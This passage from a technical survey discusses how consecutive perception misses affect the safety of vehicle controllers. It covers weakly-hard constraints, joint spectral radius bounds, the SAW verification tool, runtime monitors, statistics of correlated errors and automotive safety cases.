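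times its original value. The vehicle therefore returns to its line even if perception fails in six of every seven frames. With seven misses in every eight frames the factor is 1.07, and the offset grows without limit.

In this example, the offset shrinks in the long run if the share of misses stays below about 87%. The length of the bursts determines how far the vehicle strays in the meantime. Six misses in a row take it to almost three times its initial offset. The constraint $(60, 70)$ allows the same share of misses as $(6, 7)$, and the offset still shrinks to a third of its initial value over 70 frames, but a burst of 60 misses would first multiply it by about 56,000.

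A vehicle that has to stay within 1 m of its line under $(6, 7)$ must therefore start within 33 cm of it. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) makes the same point about nonlinear systems that are stable only near their target. Skipped corrections can push such a system out of the region where the controller works, so the set of safe starting states is usually smaller than when no corrections are skipped.

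### What the controller does during a miss

When perception fails, a controller can apply no command, hold its last command, or predict the state from a model of the vehicle and act on the prediction.

Holding the last command works badly here. A good frame reduces the offset from $x$ to $0.3\,x$, but the held command is still $-0.9\,x$, so the offset becomes $-0.54\,x$ after one missed frame and $-1.55\,x$ after two. The controller therefore tolerates one miss in every two frames, but with two in every three the vehicle swings further and further from side to side.

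Prediction works best when the model is accurate. Without disturbances, the controller keeps shrinking the offset by 70% per frame, however long the burst lasts. If gusts move the vehicle by up to 2 cm per frame, the prediction can be wrong by 20 cm after six missed frames and by 97 cm after thirteen.

The best option depends on the system. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (2025), compared holding the last command with applying no command on four controllers, including one for an F1Tenth model race car. Holding gave smaller deviations in most cases. When a system changes little between steps, the last command stays roughly right for a while. The vehicle in the example removes 70% of its offset in one frame, so its last command is soon out of date.

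### Checking every permitted pattern

In the first example, only the number of misses matters, because multiplying by 1.2 and 0.3 gives the same result in either order. With a held command, the order matters too. Alternating good and missed frames leaves 29% of the original offset after four frames, but two good frames followed by two missed ones leave 46%. An analysis therefore has to cover every permitted order.

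A graph can describe each of these limits on misses. For a limit of $m$ misses in a row, it needs $m+1$ nodes, which record how many misses have occurred since the last good frame. A miss leads to the next node and a good frame leads back to the first. The last node allows only a good frame. For a general $(m, K)$ limit, which allows at most $m$ misses in any $K$ consecutive steps, each node records the outcomes of the last $K-1$ steps. This takes 11 nodes for $(2, 5)$. Every path through the graph is a permitted pattern.

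For a linear system, each step multiplies the state by a matrix, one for good frames and another for missed ones. The analyst looks for the fastest average growth that any permitted sequence can produce:

$$\rho = \lim_{n \to \infty}\ \max_{\text{permitted sequences}} \big\lVert M_n \cdots M_2 M_1 \big\rVert^{1/n}.$$

This quantity is the joint spectral radius, restricted to the permitted sequences. If $\rho < 1$, the state shrinks in the long run under every permitted sequence. In the scalar example without held commands, $\rho$ is $0.896^{1/7} \approx 0.984$ for $(6, 7)$ and 1.009 for $(7, 8)$.

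The exact value is hard to calculate for larger matrices, so researchers approximate it. *Convergence Rate Abstractions* uses the largest average growth over permitted patterns of finite length. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) estimates control performance over short windows. It evaluates every permitted pattern of the window's length, holding the last command after a miss, and uses the worst result.

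Much of the research has limited only the number of consecutive misses. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) criticises this approach as too pessimistic for other kinds of constraint. In the scalar example, for instance, a limit of seven misses in a row permits seven misses in every eight frames, and the offset grows. A limit of seven misses in any 16 frames also permits seven in a row, but the nine good frames then reduce the offset to less than a thousandth of its size.

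A joint spectral radius below 1 does not limit the peak, so it cannot establish safety. Xu and colleagues therefore calculate a bound on how far a system can deviate from the path it would follow without misses. Their race car's controller runs every 20 ms, applies no command after a miss, and must keep the deviation below 0.01. With at most one miss in a row, the joint spectral radius is 0.944 and the bound is 0.0070. With up to two, the radius rises to 0.959 and the bound to 0.0169. The car is stable in both cases, but the analysis confirms its safety only in the first. The bound is conservative, so the car might still be safe with two misses in a row.

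The study compared three ways of calculating the deviation on four systems. The crudest allows any matrix at any step and ignores the graph, and its bounds grew without limit for nearly every system. The second keeps a separate reachable set for each node of the graph and gave finite bounds for only one system. The third follows every permitted pattern exactly for a fixed number of steps, then encloses the resulting states in simple shapes and starts again. It gave a finite bound wherever the calculation finished within an hour. Following the patterns for more steps makes the bound tighter, but the computing time grows exponentially.

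Xu and colleagues use a faster method, drawing permitted patterns at random until a statistical test accepts that at least 99% of all permitted patterns stay within a deviation bound. With five controllers sharing a processor that could run only two of them per step, sampling found a safe schedule, while the exact method failed after running 55 times as long. The untested patterns do no harm here because the result is one specific schedule, which the researchers then check exactly. A developer of a perception system can't do this final check because nobody chooses the order of the network's misses, and the remaining 1% of patterns could include the longest bursts.

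### The SAW tool

Matrix products do not work for nonlinear systems. *SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that instead divides the safe region into a grid of cells. For each cell, the program Flow* calculates which cells the system can reach in one step, both with and without the controller's command. A cell is unsafe if the system could leave the safe region from it in that step.

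SAW then works backwards through $K$ steps to find the cells from which the system stays in the safe region with up to $m$ misses, in any order. It removes any of these cells that lead to a cell that has already failed the test, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. From the remaining cells, the system stays safe forever, because any permitted pattern splits into blocks of $K$ steps with at most $m$ misses each. The test is slightly stricter than necessary because it allows $m$ misses at the end of one block and another $m$ at the start of the next, which the constraint can forbid.

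Huang and colleagues tested six small systems on a desktop computer, and SAW confirmed that all six were safe from the chosen starting states:

| System | State variables | Permitted misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, linear | 2 | 2 in 5 | 72.9 s |
| 2, linear | 2 | 1 in 10 | 10.4 s |
| 3, linear | 2 | 2 in 10 | 183.3 s |
| 4, nonlinear | 1 | 2 in 100 | 80.6 s |
| 5, nonlinear | 1 | 1 in 5 | 4.7 s |
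| 6, nonlinear | 2 | 2 in 15 | 750.8 s |

An earlier method by some of the same researchers confirmed none of them. It reduced the whole state to a single number and required the system to be exponentially stable without misses, which ruled out the last two systems.

If SAW finds no safe starting states, the system may still be safe. For the fifth system, SAW found a safe interval from −1.56 to 1.32, but it found none when Flow* used time steps three times as long. Finer grids also help SAW find safe states, but they limit the size of the systems it can handle. With 50 divisions per variable, two variables give 2,500 cells and four give 6.25 million. SAW assumes perfect sensors, so the only failure it models is a command that does not arrive.

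### From missed deadlines to missed objects

When a network output is late or a camera frame is lost, the controller can detect that a deadline has passed without a new command, and can then hold the last command or use a prediction. It cannot detect a missed object this way, because the network still produces an output, which looks the same as the output for an empty road. In the running example, the controller therefore makes the car speed up, which is worse than applying no command.

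Holding the last command would suit this car well. It brakes at a constant rate, so a held command keeps it on its planned path. However, the software can hold the command only if it recognises that the other vehicle is still there, which requires a tracker that has already detected that vehicle.

A confident wrong output is harder to deal with than a missing one. If the network in the scalar example reports the offset with the wrong sign, the controller steers away from the line, and the offset becomes $2.1\,x$ instead of the $1.2\,x$ that follows a miss. The offset still shrinks over time if this happens in one of every two frames, since $2.1 \times 0.3 = 0.63$, but it grows if it happens in two of every three. With misses, the offset shrinks even when six of every seven frames are lost. The controller also has no reason to switch to prediction after a wrong output, because the output looks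 like a valid measurement. In the taxiing study by Chakraborty and colleagues, disagreement between several networks did not reliably reveal such errors, so a controller could not have counted them.

An analyst can include wrong outputs in a weakly-hard constraint if their size is also limited. For example, the vehicle from the earlier sections corrects half of its reported offset. If the error can reach 2 m in every frame, the vehicle can end up 2 m from its line. If the error can reach 2 m in at most one of any five consecutive frames and is at most 0.2 m in the others, the vehicle stays within 1.13 m. Without a limit on size, a single wrong output could cause any manoeuvre the vehicle can perform.

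### Perception networks in the 2025 chapter

The chapter by Xu and colleagues covers both missed deadlines and neural networks, but applies weakly-hard constraints only to the deadlines. For a network, it assumes that each estimate can be off by up to a fixed amount or percentage, and calculates how far the reachable sets spread. The researchers use this to divide limited computing power among several networks. In a simulated race car, larger networks for the track width and the sideways position helped more than a larger one for the heading.

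They name the combined effect of several imperfections as an open problem. This effect can be considerable even in the scalar example. If the network's estimate of the offset can be wrong by 20%, a good frame can leave an offset of $0.48\,x$ instead of $0.3\,x$. The vehicle then tolerates only four misses in every five frames ($1.2^4 \times 0.48 \approx 0.995$) instead of six in seven. An analyst who calculated the limits on misses and estimation error separately would approve a combination that makes the vehicle diverge.

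The chapter also tests a substitute for late outputs. A small network on the vehicle gives a quick estimate with an average error of 43%, and about 0.2 seconds after the image, a larger network on a remote server gives one with an error of 21%. In simulations of an F1Tenth car braking to a stop, the average score for deviation from the ideal path was 27 for a controller that combined both estimates, compared with 41 for the remote network alone and 114 for the local one alone. The simulated errors were random draws from normal distributions, so the result does not cover conditions that degrade both networks for several seconds.

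### A miss budget for the stopped car

In the example that Salvi and colleagues adapted from Salay and colleagues, a crash takes 14 consecutive misses, nine before the tracker loses the vehicle and five more before the collision. A developer might therefore set the constraint $(13, 14)$.

That limit is too weak because it considers only one burst. Suppose the network misses the vehicle 13 times in a row, detects it once and then misses it another 13 times. In the first burst, the car speeds up for 0.4 seconds after the tracker drops the vehicle. The single detection restores the track, and the car brakes hard for one second until the tracker drops the vehicle again. By then the car is 8.5 m from the vehicle at 6.3 m/s and could still stop in time. But after speeding up for another 0.4 seconds, it is 5.8 m away at 7.5 m/s and needs 9.8 m to stop.

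The window therefore has to be longer. An emergency stop after the first burst takes 3.2 seconds, or 32 frames. A limit of 13 misses in any 45 frames keeps the tracker from dropping the vehicle again before the car has stopped. Developers would find such limits by using a model of the car and its tracker to check every pattern of misses that a limit permits, as SAW does for smaller systems.

In their own safety case, Salvi and colleagues treat every hazardous miss as a crash, regardless of the sequence of misses. They estimate that the detector makes such a miss in up to 23% of frames in the permitted conditions, and assume one stopped car every 500 m. Together these give 0.00051 crashes per frame, or one every 3.3 minutes at 10 frames a second. Errors about correlation cannot affect this result, but no developer could accept it. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row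 would be about one in a billion. A tested miss budget would give a figure between these extremes, based on how misses actually follow one another.

### Who enforces the limit?

The main objection to weakly-hard constraints for perception is that nothing in a neural network enforces them, whereas a scheduler can. *Guaranteed on-line weakly-hard real-time systems* (Bernat and Cayssials, 2001) describes a scheduler that runs tasks in any order until a limit is at risk, then switches to a "panic mode" for which tests guarantee that the critical tasks finish on time. A detector has no comparable mode that guarantees it will find the vehicle in the next frame. The 16-second miss that Kaul and colleagues describe lasted about 160 annotated frames, compared with a budget of 13.

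Developers can still use the limit as a requirement. Salvi and colleagues' detector has to meet a single-frame target, under which a miss during a long burst counts the same as any other. With a limit of 13 misses in 45 frames, testers know which sequences to look for and which they can ignore. The requirement also doesn't depend on a model of why misses cluster. Testing can show that a detector breaks the limit, but a finite number of drives without a violation doesn't prove that it never will.

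A runtime monitor can enforce a limit indirectly by changing what the car does. When an object on the car's path disappears from the detections without having moved out of the way, the monitor counts the missed frames. Before the count exceeds the limit, it switches to a behaviour that does not depend on the detector, such as continuing to brake. In the running example without a tracker, the monitor must switch by the fourth missed frame, because an emergency stop after the fifth is too late. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* adds that such a correction should interfere as little as possible, since a car that always brakes is safe but useless, and notes that interference is not easy to measure.

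Results for existing monitors are discouraging. Salvi and colleagues trained several to recognise unreliable conditions from the weather, the scene, the time of day and the image quality. About 0.5% of the test images within the permitted conditions contained a hazardous miss. Their own monitor caught none of these and wrongly rejected 3% of the images. A neural network caught most of them but wrongly rejected 77% of the images, more than a monitor that decided at random (43%). Salvi and colleagues consider their monitor's few false alarms an advantage and attribute the lack of safety gain to the already favourable conditions. These monitors judged single images, so the test does not show how well a monitor could count consecutive misses. Such a count, like a tracker, cannot start before the first detection.

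Finally, developers can accept that the network will sometimes break the limit and bound how often. If the analysis proves that the car cannot crash while the limit holds, the probability of a crash is at most the probability that the limit is broken. Suppose the limit is 13 consecutive misses and an approach lasts 40 frames, which contain 27 windows of 14 consecutive frames. If each window has at most a one-in-a-million probability of consisting entirely of misses, the probability of breaking the limit during an approach is at most 27 in a million, however the misses are correlated.

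This bound depends on the probability of 14 misses in a row, which is 0.27% for the chain with 80% repeats. A tracker with a longer memory would reduce that probability, but it would not help with a vehicle that the network never recognises. If the network never recognises one stopped vehicle in 10,000, the limit fails in at least one approach in 10,000, whatever budget the developer chooses.

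## Estimating error sequences from recorded data

An analyst has to use recordings to estimate the parameters of a Markov chain or a hidden-condition model, or to set a limit on consecutive misses. Separate images give only the miss rate, so estimating how long bursts of misses last requires consecutive labelled frames. These frames show burst lengths only for the conditions the vehicle met and the path it drove, which may differ from its path under the network's control. They also provide much less information than the same number of independent frames, because neighbouring frames tend to contain the same errors.

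### How many independent frames a recording is worth

In the chain with 80% repeats, a miss follows a miss with probability 0.8 and follows a detection with probability 0.0105. The difference between these two probabilities is the correlation between neighbouring frames, $\lambda = 0.79$. Frames that are $k$ steps apart have correlation $\lambda^k$, as in first-order coloured noise, so the variance of a long average grows by the same factor as before. If $\bar m$ is the share of missed frames among $n$ consecutive frames and $p$ is the true miss rate, then

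$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar m) \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The last factor is 8.5, so 8.5 consecutive frames provide as much information as one independent frame. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so an interval computed as if frames were independent is too narrow by a factor of about 2.9.

For a recording of 10,000 frames, or nearly 17 minutes, a developer who treated the frames as independent would report a miss rate of 5% plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. The correct margin is 1.2 points, the same as for 1,176 independent frames. *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* (2015) uses the variance of a two-state Markov chain to calculate how long the chain must run for a required precision. A margin of half a point requires about 62,000 frames, or 1.7 hours, compared with 7,300 if the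 frames were independent.

The factor of 8.5 applies only to this chain. In the earlier example of easy and difficult approaches, the correlation between any two frames of an approach is $c = 0.64$, however far apart they are. The effective sample size of $n$ frames from one approach is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}.$$

Forty frames are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no approach is ever worth more than 1.6, however long it lasts.

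*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), which concerns repeated security tests, points out that this formula describes only the precision of an average and does not determine the probability of seeing no failure at all. Nor does the formula determine the probability of a long burst of misses. Suppose the network never misses the vehicle on 92.4% of approaches and misses it in 65.8% of frames on the others. The average miss rate and the correlation, and therefore the effective sample size, are the same as for the mixture of 1% and 81%. But the network misses 14 given frames in a row on 0.02% of approaches, compared with 0.26% for that mixture.

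### Treating the approach as the unit

A developer can avoid modelling the correlation by treating each approach as one observation. The confidence interval is then calculated from one result per approach, such as the share of missed frames or whether a burst of five occurred, and the frames within an approach can depend on each other in any way. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq et al., 2026) calculates performance per recording for this reason.

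For more complicated measures, one can estimate a confidence interval by resampling whole recordings. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with the 6,019 annotated validation frames of nuScenes, which come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. It draws 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the evaluated frames of each, and recalculates the result. It repeats this 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

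The right resampling unit may be larger than a scene, because scenes from the same drive share the weather and the route. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) therefore resamples whole driving logs as well as single scenes, and treats a change as supported only if both intervals exclude zero. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) compares several units on 27,000 trials from 4,425 runs in 704 videos of 352 actors. Resampling videos instead of trials widened the intervals by a factor of up to 2.12, while resampling actors captured little further dependence.

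The correct margin of error depends on what causes the correlation between frames. The table gives the 95% margin around a 5% miss rate for 250 approaches of 40 frames each. Treating all 10,000 frames as independent would give a margin of 0.4 percentage points in every case.

| Frames used | Chain with 80% repeats | Easy and difficult approaches |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | ±1.2 points | ±2.2 points |
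| Every 20th frame (500) | ±1.9 points | ±2.5 points |
| One frame per approach (250) | ±2.7 points | ±2.7 points |

Thinning the data to every 20th frame makes the remaining frames nearly independent in the chain (correlation below 0.01), but it discards more than half the information about the miss rate and all the information about burst lengths. If some approaches are harder than others, thinning within an approach does not remove the resulting correlation, but one frame per approach is then almost as informative as all 40.

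An analyst can cut a long drive without separate approaches into blocks and resample them like scenes. The blocks have to be much longer than the correlation lasts. For the chain, one-second blocks give intervals about 21% too narrow, and five-second blocks about 4%. Longer blocks leave fewer to resample. The 17-minute recording contains 200 five-second blocks but only 17 one-minute blocks. Blocks from one drive also share that day's weather, so they provide no information about other days.

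### Measuring what follows a miss

The miss rate after a miss is easier to estimate than the probability of a long burst. The 10,000 frames of the chain contain about 500 misses, so the estimated miss rate after a miss is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. The probability of five misses in a row, $0.05 \times 0.8^4$, then lies between 1.7% and 2.4%, ignoring the uncertainty in the 5% overall miss rate. Counting the approaches in which the network missed all five critical frames gives a wider interval, 0.7% to 4.6% for five such approaches in 250, but this interval remains correct even if the misses do not follow a chain.

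To check the chain, an analyst can estimate the miss rate separately after one miss, after two in a row, and so on, but there is little data for long runs. Of the 500 misses, about 256 are the fourth or later in their burst. Only 34 are the thirteenth or later, and these come from about seven bursts.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* notes that the size of perception errors often varies more closely with state than with time. The earlier test, which compares repeated misses with the miss rate in each distance band, does not show how much random variation to expect. To estimate that variation, the analyst can shuffle the recorded outputs among the approaches, separately at each distance. This keeps the miss rate at each distance but removes any persistence within an approach. If the real recordings contain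 more pairs of consecutive misses than 95% of the shuffled versions, the misses cluster even after accounting for distance.

This test needs little data if misses are common. With 300 approaches, nine frames each in a distance band and a miss rate of 5%, the analyst would expect about six pairs of consecutive misses if distance explains the errors and 96 if the errors follow the chain. With a miss rate of 0.1% and the same persistence, there is a 46% chance that the band contains no misses. The test is therefore least informative for the detectors closest to being safe enough. If misses still cluster within a distance band, the analyst can add recent outputs to the state or fit a hidden mode.

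### How few long bursts a dataset contains

Suppose a developer records $n$ independent approaches and finds no dangerous burst. If the probability of a burst per approach is $q$, this happens with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Gottschalk and colleagues use the same formula to estimate how much test data a perception system needs. If none of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes contained a dangerous burst, the upper bound on the probability of one would still be 2% per scene. Lowering the bound to one in a million per approach takes three million approaches without a burst. At four seconds each, these approaches last 3,300 hours. If there is one stopped car every 500 m, as Salay and colleagues assume, the test vehicle has to drive 1.5 million km. A single burst during the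 test raises the requirement to 4.7 million approaches.

The formula also requires the approaches to be independent of one another. If a burst on one approach is followed by a burst on the next with probability $c$, the bound becomes about $3/(n(1-c))$. For $c = 0.5$, the developer needs six million approaches instead of three million. The developer cannot estimate $c$ from a test without any bursts. Approaches to the same location may also be dependent. If bursts depend entirely on the location, three million approaches to 300 locations without a burst only limit the share of locations with bursts to about 1%.

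Software engineers face this question when they test a program many times without a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much an assessor's conclusions suffer if tests assumed to be independent are correlated. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) warns that in the worst case even the slightest correlation between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic. Salako's method combines evidence from before the tests with the test results to derive a conservative bound without assuming independence.

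Testing in a chosen condition can reduce the amount of driving needed. Suppose fleet data show that low sun affects one approach in 1,000. If 3,000 approaches in low sun produce no burst, then low sun contributes at most about one burst per million approaches overall. The developer still needs about three million approaches to set the same limit for conditions that nobody has identified.

### Extrapolating from short bursts

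Long bursts are rare, and estimating their frequency by extending a curve fitted to short bursts is imprecise, even if burst lengths are geometric and the curve needs only one parameter. In that case, with the estimated repeat rate of 80% plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, the highest estimate of the share of bursts that reach 14 frames is three times the lowest.

The larger risk is that long bursts have a different cause from short ones. Suppose that half of the ongoing bursts end at each frame, except that one burst in 1,000 comes from a vehicle that the network never recognises and lasts for the whole approach of 40 frames. A recording of 1,000 bursts has a 37% chance of containing no such vehicle, and the geometric curve would then fit the data very well. It would put the share of bursts that reach 14 frames at 0.012%, when the true share is 0.11%. For 30 frames, the curve would underestimate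 the share by a factor of more than 500,000.

Extreme-value theory offers a more flexible curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. Among bursts longer than some threshold, the share that exceeds it by more than $x$ frames is approximately

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail falls. At $\xi = 0$ the curve becomes exponential. With 50 bursts above the threshold, the usual estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of about 0.14. At ten times the scale, the share is 0.005% for $\xi = 0$ and 0.85% for $\xi = 0.28$, which is two standard errors higher. An honest interval is therefore so wide that the extrapolation hardly helps, and it still assumes that the recording includes every cause of long bursts.

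### From single frames to sequences in a safety case

The safety case by Salay and colleagues uses such estimates to calculate the probability of a crash as the product of three numbers: how often a hazardous driving scenario occurs, how often the misperception pattern occurs within it, and how often the pattern leads to a crash. Testers measure only single-frame error rates, so the second number has to be calculated from those rates using linking expressions.

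For the stopped car, the pattern is at least 14 misses, in any order, during an approach of at most 55 frames. Assuming independent misses, the linking expression is

$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}\,p^l\,(1-p)^{55-l}.$$

The researchers evaluated it separately for crowded and uncrowded scenes, using the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the miss rate $p$.

| Scenes | Test frames | Miss rate | Upper limit | Bound on the pattern |
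|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the bound is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Almost 90% of it comes from the crowded scenes, where the evidence is three missed frames out of 67.

Correlation affects this calculation through both the confidence interval and the linking expression. The interval is calculated as if all test frames were independent. If the 1,479 frames were as correlated as consecutive frames of the chain, the upper limit would be 9.5% instead of 6.7%, and the bound for uncrowded scenes would be about 45 times as high. Correlation has a larger effect through the linking expression. With a miss rate of 6.7% and a repeat probability of 80%, about 3% of approaches contain 14 misses in a row, which is more than 2,500 times the bound. Salay and colleagues acknowledge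 that unusual cars need a different expression, but do not derive one.

A linking expression can also do without any assumption about correlation. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, consider a car that fails to brake only if its distance estimate is too large in every frame. As with a run of misses, this cannot happen more often than in any one of the frames, so

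$$P(\text{all frames fail}) \leq \min_j P(\text{frame } j \text{ fails}).$$

For the five critical frames of the running example, this is the 5% upper limit given earlier, 2.4 times the chain's true figure. Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the independent result only to argue that a system is unsafe. They regard independence as the most optimistic plausible case, so a system fails if its predicted risk is too high even under that assumption.

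Additional frames do not lower their bound, so the detector has to be reliable in a single frame. In one example, obstacles occur less than once per 1,000 km and the detector fails in less than one frame in 1,000, which together guarantee less than one collision per million km. If the true rates are half these limits, showing with 90% confidence that the rates are below the limits takes roughly 16,000 sampled frames and 26,500 km of road data. The frames would have to come from different approaches for the binomial formula to apply. Testers also must not choose frames using the sensors' own output, for instance by picking those in which the system estimates that an obstacle is near, because this would leave out obstacles the system failed to see.

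### What recent safety cases and standards require

Developers can avoid the linking expression by testing whole encounters. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW validated its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. A sensor fails if it does not detect an obstacle early enough for the car to stop, so a burst of misses counts as one failure or none. In an illustrative example, testers re-enact a rare scenario 1,000 times on a test track, with speeds and positions drawn at random from a model of fleet data. If a sensor fails $k$ times in $n$ encounters, the framework estimates its failure probability as

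$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which is about 0.1% after 1,000 encounters without a failure. This is an average over the plausible values, and the 95% upper bound is 0.3%. Testers record the raw sensor data and can run later software versions on them, so a software change does not require new drives. This is sound up to the first detection, because the car does not react to the obstacle before then.

A thousand encounters are far too few to support a bound of one in a million. The framework gets closer to that bound by combining sensors. For three sensors that fail 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters, a two-out-of-three vote has an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 90,000 if the sensors fail independently. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100 times as much data. The framework recommends modelling shared causes explicitly, but notes that the strength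 of a dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures.

According to the framework, the safety standards also fall short. ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics and software, requires developers to resolve every error they identify, and no perception network can meet that requirement. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as those caused by a detector's limited performance. For Level 3 automation and above, it suggests breaking down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into requirements for its components, but it is vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, assumes that developers have already completed this step. By the framework's account, none of the three standards explains how to turn a limit on crashes into a limit on bursts, or specifies which linking expression is acceptable.

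Published safety arguments handle error sequences in different ways. Salvi and colleagues had evidence only from single images and counted every hazardous miss as a crash. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) includes correlation in a theorem about how far a robot can travel safely. The theorem uses a function for how much the robot learns about an unsafe region from repeated observations. This function is deliberately conservative because a region that is hard to detect at one step will probably be hard to detect at the next.
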